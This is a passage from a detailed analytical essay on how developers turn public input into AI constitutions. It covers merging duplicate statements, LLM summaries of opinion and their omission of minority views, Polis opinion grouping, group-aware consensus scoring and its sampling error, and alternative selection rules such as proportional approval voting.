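A short second vote would address both problems. Organizers could show a few dozen participants each merged statement alongside its sources and ask whether anything important is missing. The Anthropic table has 34 merged or retained statements, so this would have been a small addition to an exercise that collected more than 38,000 votes.

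Some newer methods automate the merge. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) clusters candidate principles, takes the five closest to the center of each cluster and has GPT-4.1 summarize them. An earlier method picked one principle from each cluster at random. Five principles represent more of a cluster's values than one does, and summarizing whole clusters sometimes produced long principles that merely listed details. But the five most central principles are also the most typical, so the summary is likely to leave out a request with an unusual condition attached.

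### Whether repetition should count

US agencies also have to decide whether repetition should give an idea extra weight, but on a much larger scale. They must invite public comments on proposed regulations, and advocacy groups often give their supporters a text to send in.

Spangher and colleagues measured how much of the record consists of such copies. They grouped 10.8 million comments into clusters using MinHash, which breaks texts into short overlapping pieces and estimates how many pieces two texts share. Of the resulting clusters, 98.7% contained a single comment, but 424 had more than 1,000 comments each and together made up 20.3% of all comments. The largest, on a 2017 review of national monuments, had about 98,000. Their analysis counts each cluster once, so a campaign of 50,000 letters counts the same as one letter.

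*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the statute governing the public comment process doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that it focuses more on the substance of unique arguments. The government's *Commenter's Checklist* tells the public that commenting "is not a vote". *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) notes that agencies may leave copies from a mass-mail campaign off the public website.

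Counts are also easy to manipulate. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this and saw one total jump from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). For another proposal, reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true count was just over 164,000.

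In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, law professor Nina Mendelson makes the best case for paying attention to how many comments an agency receives. Many regulations involve value judgments, and the public's views are relevant to them. Mendelson argues that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss a comment, since companies also pay professionals to draft theirs. A large volume of comments can alert an agency to an overlooked perspective, resistance or a widespread misunderstanding. When many people wrote to the US Department of Transportation asking to be able to switch off their airbags, largely because of unfounded fears, the department held focus groups and decided that a public information campaign would be better than widespread deactivation.

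In that example, the number of comments prompted an investigation but did not settle the outcome. A developer could likewise treat 40 complaints about medical warnings as a good reason to check how often the model gives them, whatever weight the complaint later receives in training.

The case against counting is weaker for the two developers' exercises than for regulations. Anyone can comment on a regulation, so the count largely reflects which groups organized. Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their participants individually, and in a recruited sample the number of people who raise a point ordinarily estimates how common it is. But Anthropic's voting rule and moderation had already made the surviving statements a poor record of that number. Thirteen statements on honesty survived partly because people had phrased the idea thirteen different ways. Merging what was left therefore seems right,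 but the count should have been recorded earlier.

Software can't reliably distinguish campaign copies from independent statements. Spangher and colleagues note that newer campaigns vary the sentence order and substitute synonyms, so MinHash misses them. Embeddings would catch more of these versions, but they would also group statements from people who reached the same view independently. Najera and colleagues identified form letters by an exact match on the first 500 characters, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. That rule avoids most false matches between independent writers, but if someone adds a personal story below a standard opening, the rule removes the story too.

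When analysts merge duplicate statements into one wording, they can still record how many people raised the idea, how many of them did so before seeing anyone else's statements, and how many used identical text. Huang and colleagues also mention the option of keeping every statement and picking principles in training according to their level of agreement. That would give more weight to popular ideas, which aren't necessarily the ones people care about most.

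### The weight left after merging

Merging was supposed to keep any idea from gaining weight through repetition, but the finished constitution still has many principles on some subjects and one on others. The number on each subject depends on how broadly the subject is defined. A count for truthfulness might include only principles that contain the words "truth", "truthful" or "honest", or it might also include those on accuracy, misinformation, deception and admitting limits.

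| Subject and rule | Principles | Number | Chance per random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, strict | 2, 11, 16, 39, 72 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Truthfulness, broad | The same five plus 26, 29, 43, 44, 54, 62, 68, 73 | 13 | 17.3% |
| Disability | 14 | 1 | 1.3% |

Truthfulness therefore has 5 to 13 times the weight of disability. Adding the principles on objectivity, balanced information, other sources and multiple correct answers (12, 23, 37 and 42) would raise the upper figure to 17.

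Merging widened one of these gaps. Before merging, the table had 13 statements on honesty and reliability and three on disability, a ratio of about 4 to 1; afterward, it had eight and one. The team kept finer distinctions within honesty than within disability, where it merged "adaptable", "accessible" and "understanding" into a single principle. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, and nobody seems to have intended the combined effect.

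Some near-duplicates also remain. Principles 43 and 44 both discourage misinformation, and 58 and 67 both concern boundaries. Principle 39 combines kindness, honesty, objectivity and helpfulness, although the last three each have principles of their own.

Merging everything on honesty into one principle would have erased important differences. Principle 68 discourages giving information the AI isn't highly confident in, while principle 73 favors admitting that the AI doesn't have definite answers. The child who wrote about the father's pills wanted an answer with the uncertainty stated plainly. Principle 73 supports that, but principle 68 could lead the model to give no answer.

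If each principle is equally likely to be picked, analysts can't keep such distinctions without giving the topic more weight. They could avoid this by sorting the principles into themes and having the software pick a theme first, then a principle within it. With 20 themes, honesty and disability would each account for 5% of picks, however many principles they contained. The analysts would then have to decide what counts as a theme. If they split honesty into telling the truth and admitting uncertainty, its share would rise to 9.5% (2 of 21 themes).

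## Summarizing opinion with language models

A summary condenses more than a merge does, reducing hundreds of comments on different points to a few paragraphs. A summary of comments on medical answers might read, "Participants wanted honest and careful medical information." That sentence covers the comment about the father's pills, but someone writing a rule from the summary alone would not learn about the page of warnings.

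### One pass or several stages

In the simplest design, the analyst puts all the comments into one prompt and asks for a summary. In a single step, the model selects the important points, estimates how common they are and words them, leaving no record of these choices.

In a staged design, the model first summarizes single comments or small batches, then combines the results. People can inspect each stage, but summarizing in small batches can drop uncommon views. Suppose an analyst splits 1,000 comments at random into 100 batches of ten, and each batch summary mentions a point only if at least three comments raise it. A point that 10% of people raise would appear in about 7% of the batch summaries. If the next stage applies the same rule to groups of ten batch summaries, only about 3% of the groups would mention it. The final summary would almost certainly leave it out, although 100 people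 raised it. A point that 40% of people raise would appear in 83% of the batch summaries and easily reach the final summary.

The analyst can avoid this by having the model list every point in a batch with a count, or by processing one comment at a time.

### The DeliberationBank study

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public opinion. The researchers wrote five two-sided questions, such as whether US tariffs would do good or harm, and five open questions, such as how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, making 3,000 opinions in total.

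Five models then produced 750 summaries of these opinions, and another 4,500 people judged them. Each judge wrote an opinion on the question and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The judge also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how a person with a given opinion would score a summary from 0 to 1. They had 18 models summarize sets of 10 to 300 opinions, three times at each size. DeliberationJudge then scored each summary against every opinion in the set it summarized. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini.

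Scores improved until the sets reached about 100 comments and then leveled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. Later comments may instead mostly repeat earlier ones. Either way, an average score isn't very informative about rare points, which are a main reason to collect more than 100 comments.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each writer whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were worse at representing the people who answered yes than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

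The researchers also used software to find unusual comments. It sorted comments by stance on the tariff question and by topic on the AI question, then picked out those whose embeddings lay in sparse areas. On average, these comments scored 0.03 lower than the rest for tariffs and 0.04 lower for AI. The average gap across all ten original questions was 0.036. Random groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

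### How large the minority gaps are

The 0-to-1 scale makes the gaps look smaller than they are. It covers eight points of the original rating scale because the researchers also had to fit the comparisons onto it. On the five-point scale the judges used, 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point, 0.036 is about 0.3, and 0.02 is less than 0.2. The largest gap is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

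An average gap in coverage between minority and other opinions can come from slightly weaker coverage of every minority opinion or from the complete omission of some. If an opinion scored 0.65 when a summary included it and 0.25 when it didn't, a gap of 0.08 would mean that the omission rate was 20 percentage points higher for minority opinions than for others, and a gap of 0.02 would mean it was 5 points higher. Complete omission is worse for a developer, who can't write a rule based on an opinion that the summary leaves out.

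Across the ten questions, the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models, even though they differed greatly in size. This gives little reason to think a more capable model would solve the problem, though all 18 date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

Most people who considered themselves in the minority were not the ones the software flagged as unusual. The study's figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 tariff opinions were in both groups, when about 12 would be expected by chance. One person who was unsure what tariffs would do felt in the minority, though many others had written much the same thing. The software flagged another person's answer about using AI to help ferment kombucha, but that person didn't claim to hold a minority view.

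Developers usually use "minority" to mean the people on the less popular side of a question, and neither group quite fits that description. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual reasons within each side. A team worried that a summary will leave out people who want fewer warnings would have to compare its coverage of the two sides directly.

### Models as judges of summaries

Paying people to compare a summary with hundreds of opinions is expensive, so researchers often use models as judges. In the DeliberationBank study, general-purpose models judged summaries using the same instructions as the human judges. The correlation between model and human scores never exceeded 0.4 on any dimension, and the best general-purpose model in the overall comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.2. The DeliberationJudge model reached about 0.48 and took 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most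 of the other models took more than eight seconds.

Some of the shortfall is probably noise in the human ratings. Only one person made each judgment, so the study can't show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. But DeliberationJudge matched the same ratings much more closely, so the general-purpose models must have missed a real pattern in them.

DeliberationJudge and people each ranked five models for representativeness, and the rank correlation was 0.60. About one random ordering in six would do at least that well, so this is weak evidence that the judge agrees with people. The minority gaps all depend on the judge's scores. If it gives lower scores when an opinion has unusual wording, the gaps are too large, and if it misses subtle omissions, they are too small. Asking some of the 2,000 writers whether the summary represented them would have helped to show whether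 the gaps are accurate.

### Who is missing from parliamentary summaries

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested which speakers models leave out of summaries. They had five models each summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006 (1,242 speeches) in several ways.

The usual automatic scores compare a whole summary with its whole source and can miss serious errors. In an example from the study, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. A standard measure gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, but only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase.

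Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. The swapped summary scored 0.50 with this method, and the paraphrase scored 0.56. Three experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

When summarizing the debate in one pass, most models neglected people who spoke in the middle of it. Instructing them to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this. The researchers then had the model work in stages, first summarizing each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then summarizing each heading across the debate, and finally combining the results. The scores below follow from the study's regression coefficients.

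| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One pass | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | Stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One pass | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | One pass | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | Stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Staging made coverage more even, although with GPT-5 and Claude this was partly because they covered the first speakers less well. Phi-4, a small open model, ended up covering all speakers about equally but poorly.

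Other gaps remained after staging. Summaries were less faithful to speakers of less widely used languages, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of the loss may have happened in translation. The Claude models included more of what left-of-center parties had said. Phi-4 leaned the same way, but this was measurable only after staging, because its one-pass summaries left out too many speakers. The party gaps came mainly from omissions rather than false attributions. A developer with participants in many countries should check coverage by language and political leaning, since better staging won't remove these differences.

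DeliberationBank, by contrast, found no consistent effect of order when two models summarized up to 1,000 comments. This is probably because public comments are short and repetitive, so a comment in the middle of the list often has a near-copy elsewhere. Unusual comments have no near-copy and could still be missed because of their position, so shuffling the list between runs is an easy precaution.

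### Combining opinions before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separated weighing opinions from writing the summary. A large open model, Qwen2.5-72B, recorded whether each film review was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then compared every possible set of verdicts with the reviews and chose the set that disagreed with them least, averaging any ties. Finally, a language model put the result into words.

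The table compares this method with Fusion-of-N, in which the writing model combines all the reviews itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10. Contrast is how clearly a summary shows disagreement, and groundedness is how well the reviews support the summary's claims. Each cell gives the Fusion-of-N score, followed by the score when opinions are combined first.

| Writing model | Coverage | Contrast | Groundedness |
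|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 → 6.89 | 1.18 → 6.42 | 2.16 → 7.94 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 → 7.21 | 3.25 → 6.79 | 4.96 → 8.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 → 7.03 | 6.68 → 6.63 | 8.19 → 8.17 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 → 7.13 | 6.36 → 6.71 | 8.73 → 8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 → 6.88 | 6.66 → 5.13 | 8.11 → 8.52 |

The LLaMA models improved greatly, the Qwen models hardly changed, and GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement. Some of the LLaMA gains may be due to the much larger model that processed the reviews for them. The scores also come from a general-purpose model. Aghaebe and colleagues inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and saw similar patterns, but they had chosen films on which the scores diverged.

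The formula doesn't necessarily protect minorities. Suppose 60 people want fewer warnings and 40 want more. If the formula adds up disagreements, "fewer" contradicts 40 people and "more" contradicts 60, so "fewer" wins, as it would in a majority vote. A formula that minimized the largest disagreement with any one person would protect dissenters better. The main advantage for public input is that someone has to choose the formula openly, so others can object to it, whereas a one-pass summary leaves that choice hidden in the model.

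A drawback of the fixed list of aspects is that comments about anything else drop out before the formula runs. Coding can lose ideas in a similar way when the codebook doesn't cover them.

### The Habermas Machine

The best case for machine-written syntheses comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

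People in groups of about five each wrote a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted candidate group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The software ran a ranked-choice election on those predictions. Members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

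In 75 groups, one extra person acted as a mediator, wrote a competing statement, and earned a bonus if the group preferred it. Members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

After participants criticized the initial statements, members of other groups preferred the revised versions 64% to 68% of the time. The researchers also used embeddings to estimate how much weight minority opinions had in each version. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Letting participants object to a draft may thus help minorities more than telling a model to be fair.

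The machine's advantage over human mediators was modest, and the mediators were not professionals and worked without a round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

A more basic problem is that members may endorse a statement that doesn't accurately summarize their opinions. The system looks for a statement they will accept, and it can find one by leaving out whatever divides them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every view in it. That is reasonable for a group looking for common ground, but a developer also needs to know where people disagree, because a rule will have to favor one side.

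Philosophers and political theorists have raised related objections. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a system produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered toward consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the tool gives humans a secondary role. Palomo Hernández's objection has less force against a developer who only collects comments, since there is no discussion for the machine to replace, but Volpe's still applies fully.

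Later work gives some reason for caution. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran simulations with opinions from fewer than five people and found that a simpler method, which drafts several statements and keeps the best, beat the Habermas Machine on an automatic measure. Giving the machine more candidates, up to 50, did not clearly improve its results. These simulations are weaker evidence than the original experiments because no participants voted in them.

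It is also unclear whether the results carry over to large groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that the same procedure might produce short, bland statements, and that people already find it hard to check whether a statement about 1,000 opinions is based on invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in stages. Participants could inspect every stage, but a view held by one person at each table could be left out of every table's statement.

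*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes an alternative method that writes several statements to represent a group's different perspectives. This seems better suited to writing rules, because the people choosing the rules can see the conflict between perspectives.

### Checking a summary

The most important thing to check is coverage, meaning whether the summary includes the points people made. A reader can take a random sample of 100 comments and mark whether the summary includes each one's points fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts them. The comment about the pills would count as "partly" if the summary mentioned only honesty. If the summary leaves out 20 of the 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 100 comments from each of two groups, such as speakers of two languages, the rates would have to differ by about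 11 points before the difference was clear, so readers need to check every comment from small groups. A model can mark the comments first if people check a random sample of its work.

The reader should also check the summary against the comments, splitting it into single claims and finding at least one comment that supports each. Asking the model for a verbatim quotation with every claim makes this faster. Reasons need particular care because the model may combine separate comments into a reason nobody gave. For example, some people may have asked for fewer warnings and others may have mentioned elderly parents, but perhaps nobody wrote that warnings confuse elderly parents.

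Words such as "most", "many" and "few" should match a count. Suppose 60 of 1,000 people mention warnings, and 35 of those 60 want fewer. It would be correct to write that most people who mentioned warnings wanted fewer (58%), but wrong to write that most participants did, because only 3.5% asked for that. The team can decide in advance what each word means and have the model write the summary from the counts.

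The team should run the summary several times, shuffling the comments each time, and list the points that appear in some runs but not others. If a point has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, it has about an 83% chance of appearing in at least one of five runs. At least one run should use a different model, since models often find different themes in the same comments. The model may have invented a point that appears in only one run, or the point may be a real request that the other runs missed, so someone has to look for it in the comments before dropping it.

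## Dividing participants into groups and choosing which statements pass

Organizers can let participants vote on statements and keep the ones that do best, instead of relying on a summary, but they still need a rule for what counts as best. A statement with 91% support may not be better than one with 88% if most of its opponents belong to the same minority. The Anthropic exercise used a rule meant for this situation, which sorts participants into opinion groups and favors statements that have support in all of them.

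### How Polis finds opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software sorts people into groups using only their votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.

Most of the table is empty because few people vote on every statement. In the Anthropic exercise, 1,002 participants and 275 statements make 275,550 cells, and the 38,252 votes could fill at most 14% of them. Polis drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, then fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.

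Next, principal component analysis turns the table into a map with two axes. The first axis is the combination of statements on which votes vary most, and the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If people who want fewer warnings also tend to oppose limits on offensive content, statements on both topics would count heavily toward the same axis. Two axes can leave out most of the variation in votes. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the first captured 22% and the second 6%.

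Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted less toward the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on, which is about 2.6 for someone who voted on 40 of 275. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". The correction assumes that a person's votes so far are typical of their later ones, but Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first. Small and colleagues also found a bug that nearly cancels the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

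Finally, k-means clustering sorts the people on the map into groups. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how close people are to their own group compared with the others. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one right way to find groups and that k-means is limited in the patterns it can detect. In the Anthropic exercise, Polis found two groups of 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants.

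### Group-aware consensus

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

P = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates:

group-aware consensus = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × …

The score runs from 0 to 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 pull each group's estimate toward one half when there are few votes. If four people in each of two groups vote on a late statement and all of them agree, it scores (5/6)² = 0.69, which is below 0.723, the effective cut-off in the Anthropic exercise. With five in each group, it would score 0.73 and clear the cut-off.

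Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%, with enough votes that the added numbers don't matter.

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall support | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 82% | 88% | 0.738 | Passes |
| Y | 95% | 75% | 91% | 0.713 | Fails |

Y has more support overall but fails because a quarter of the smaller group doesn't agree with it. The formula gives both groups equal influence, whatever their size. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, 28% of the smaller group, or less than 6% of all participants, could block it.

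Strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in another, so the rule doesn't quite require high support in every group. A statement with 100% support in one group and 73% in the other passes, while one with 84% in both scores 0.706 and fails. In their first public account, Huang and colleagues described a different test, writing that they kept statements that passed a threshold "within both groups".

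Scores also depend on the number of groups. Suppose the software splits the larger group in two, and both halves support X at 90%. The score for X falls to 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.664, so X fails even though nobody changed a vote. To reach the 0.723 cut-off with equal support in every group, a statement needs 85% in each of two groups but 94% in each of five. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports five groups in a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation, so the same cut-off would have been much stricter there.

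Scoring each statement by its support in the least supportive group avoids this problem, since X would stay at 0.82 after the split. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores statements this way. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, also took the lowest agreement across groups, but defined the groups by demographics rather than by votes. With many small groups, though, one is likely to score low by chance. The peacebuilder study therefore also used the algorithm behind Community Notes, a system for crowd-written notes on social media posts. This algorithm estimates how much each statement leans toward one side and how much support it has apart from that lean, without requiring anyone to choose a number of groups.

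### How stable the groups are

The largest published test, *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), analyzed 119 Polis conversations. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. The exported data don't include the earlier results, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the final votes.

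Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, which was possible for 112 conversations. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. But in more than a third of these conversations, the number of groups depended on a technical choice that few participants or organizers would know about. Each extra group also tends to lower the consensus scores.

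Across 180 conversations, six different random starting points gave identical results in 97.8% of cases. This shows only that the software is consistent when given the same history.

Polis also always chooses at least two groups, so it will divide even a public that largely agrees. Participants in the Anthropic exercise may have largely agreed. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree. The median was 0.25, the same as for a statement with 80% agreeing and 5% disagreeing. If two groups support most statements about equally, the consensus score is roughly the square of overall support, and the rule works much like an 85% supermajority. The groups then matter mainly for the few statements that divide them.

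A more direct test is to draw new samples of participants from the data, group them again and see how many people change groups. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) did this for k-means groups in a budget survey in Austin, Texas. People stayed in the same group 98.6% of the time in one year's data and 96.7% in another's. The survey data did not come from Polis, but the votes from the Anthropic exercise are public, so anyone could run the same test on them. They could also recalculate the consensus scores for each sample and count how often each statement passes.

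### Where the cut-off came from

Huang and colleagues chose 0.723 because it was the score at which the public statements reached 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's 58 principles, not because they thought a principle should have that level of support. Two people separately broke the statements into ideas and then settled their differences.

They wanted a similar length because they had not changed the training method and thought it more likely to work with a familiar kind of constitution. The similar length also made the two models easier to compare. They acknowledge that no threshold was the correct one, and that they could have matched the number of principles instead of the number of ideas.

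These are good reasons in an experiment, but they make the bar for public support depend on the length of the company's own document and on how much the popular statements overlapped. If the statements had overlapped more, the researchers would have gone further down the list to find 95 ideas, and statements with less support would have passed.

### Sampling error near the cut-off

The median statement scored 0.70, 0.023 below the cut-off. Whether such a small gap is meaningful depends on how many people voted on each statement.

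The 38,252 votes average about 139 per statement, or about 70 from each of two equal groups. A statement at the cut-off has about 85% support in each group. The standard error of one group's support is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 69.5) = 0.043. The score is the product of two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.85 × 0.043 × √2 = 0.051, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.10.

A statement that scored 0.723 could therefore plausibly have a true score from 0.62 to 0.82. A statement with a true score of 0.70 would pass about a third of the time. Half of all statements scored between 0.70 and 0.96. If those scores were evenly spread, about 50 of the passing statements were within 0.10 of the cut-off.

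The estimate assumes that the two groups are equal and fixed, that each statement got the same number of votes, and that the voters were a random sample of their group. It also assumes that no votes went to statements that moderators later removed. The margin would be ±0.11 with groups in a ratio of 708 to 386, and ±0.14 with half as many votes.

Votes were probably spread unevenly across statements. According to Gelauff, the formula that chooses the next statement to show gives a statement with ten agree votes 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagree votes. Statements near the cut-off were fairly popular and may have had more than 139 votes, but those submitted late or rejected by their first few voters probably had far fewer. The margin also does not account for uncertainty about the groups.

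Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. They may have divided by the 1,127 submitted statements instead, which gives 34. The margin of error doesn't depend on this average.

If all 1,002 participants had voted on all 275 statements, the margin of error would have narrowed only to about ±0.04, still wider than the gap between the median and the cut-off. It would be more practical to report which statements are too close to the cut-off to call and collect extra votes on those.

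### What the rule filters out

Huang and colleagues give six examples of statements that did not pass. Four had low agreement overall and would probably have failed under most selection rules. Under these four, the AI would avoid giving advice, have emotions, be an ordained minister, or not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

The other two statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed on them. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues present both as statements from the public, but they match seed statements 19 and 20, which the organizers wrote, word for word.

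The finished constitution includes principles on encouraging the common good (45) and respecting human autonomy (75). Each value passed separately, but the statements that ranked one above the other failed. A consensus rule will probably produce this result often, since people can support two values and disagree about which matters more. But a model has to favor one whenever they conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

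The complaint about the page of warnings could fail in the same way. Suppose the two groups have 65% and 35% of participants, and 80% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one want the model to leave out routine medical warnings. Overall support is 71%, but the score is only 0.44. A statement asking for more warnings would presumably score even lower. If the constitution included neither statement, the model would keep giving as many warnings as the rest of its training had taught it to, so leaving out a disputed question favors the developer's default.

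There is little evidence that the rule also favors vague statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant relationship between a statement's ambiguity and its support across opposing groups in any of four Polis datasets. Vague statements can still pass, however, and the public constitution includes calls for the response that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable".

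### Other ways to choose

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, finds almost no research on which algorithms such platforms should use. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 60 of 100 people agree with ten statements asking for fewer warnings, the other 40 agree with ten asking for more, and nobody agrees with any statement from the other side, but the constitution has room for only ten statements.

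| Rule | Statements for fewer warnings | Statements for more warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Most support overall | 10 | 0 |
| Group-aware consensus | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | 6 | 4 |
| Keep all, weight by support | 10, with 60% of picks | 10, with 40% of picks |

#### Majority support

Counting overall support is easy to explain and check, gives everyone's vote the same weight, and doesn't require dividing people into groups. But requiring only a bare majority would remove few statements from most lists. In Gelauff's conversations, about 82% of statements had more agreement than disagreement. In the Anthropic exercise, the median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements had 70% support or more in both groups.

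Organizers can instead choose the statements with the most support. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that if 51% of people agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every chosen statement can come from the first set.

CIP's *Community Models* describes a project that used group-aware consensus to write constitutions with several communities, including Sri Lankan journalists and people returning from long prison terms. CIP prefers it to majority rule because a statement fails if one group strongly rejects it. That seems a sensible safeguard when everyone will use the same model, but it also lets a small group block a change that most people want.

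#### Weighting by support

Keeping every statement and picking popular ones more often in training would remove the cut-off. A small error in a statement's score would then slightly change how often it is picked, instead of deciding whether it is included.

If the weights were the consensus scores, though, they would not differ much. The highest-scoring statement, at 0.96, would be picked only 1.4 times as often as the median one. At least a quarter of all picks would go to statements that failed the actual cut-off. The seeds on liberty and the common good would both be used and would reward opposite answers in different comparisons. Giving low scores much less weight would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide how much less.

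#### Proportional representation

Proportional methods treat statements like candidates for a committee. Halpern and colleagues define a basic standard called justified representation. For a list of k statements and a population of n participants, whenever n/k participants all agree with some statement, at least one of them must agree with something on the list.

Proportional approval voting meets this standard and stronger ones. Each person adds 1 point to a list's score for the first statement on it that they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the method chooses the list with the highest score. In the example, the sixth statement for fewer warnings adds 60/6 = 10 points, as does the fourth for more warnings (40/4). A seventh for fewer warnings would add only about 8.6, so the highest-scoring list has six statements for fewer warnings and four for more.

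*Generative Social Choice* (2023) extends this approach to statements that nobody has submitted. Participants describe their views, and a language model predicts how much each person would agree with any statement. The model also writes new statements meant to appeal to particular subsets of people. If it does both well enough, the resulting list has a guarantee of representation that covers all possible statements. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), also accounts for the length of statements, so that an opinion held by 90% of people gets 90% of the available space.

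Gelauff cites a randomized trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by the one from Polis.

Missing votes make representation hard to guarantee. Halpern and colleagues prove that if organizers decide in advance who votes on what, even justified representation may require an impractical number of participants. Their method adapts as votes come in and shows new participants the most promising statements, but each person must vote on more statements than the final list will hold. With about 38 votes per person, the list could have at most about 37 statements, far fewer than the Anthropic exercise needed.

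A proportional list also works better for readers than for training. A policymaker who reads six statements favoring fewer warnings and four favoring more can see that people disagree. But if the training software picked principles from that list at random, 60% of the comparisons would reward fewer warnings and 40% would reward more. The preference model would probably learn to score answers with fewer warnings slightly higher, and the main model, trained to maximize that score, would tend to give everyone the majority's answer.

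Proportional methods also do little for a rare request when people agree on most other things. With 75 places and 1,002 participants, 14 people who want fewer warnings are enough to qualify for representation. But justified representation is satisfied if even one of them agrees with any other principle on the list. The child who complained about the page of warnings also wanted candor, and so would count as represented by a constitution that included a principle on honesty but never mentioned warnings.

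## Writing the principle

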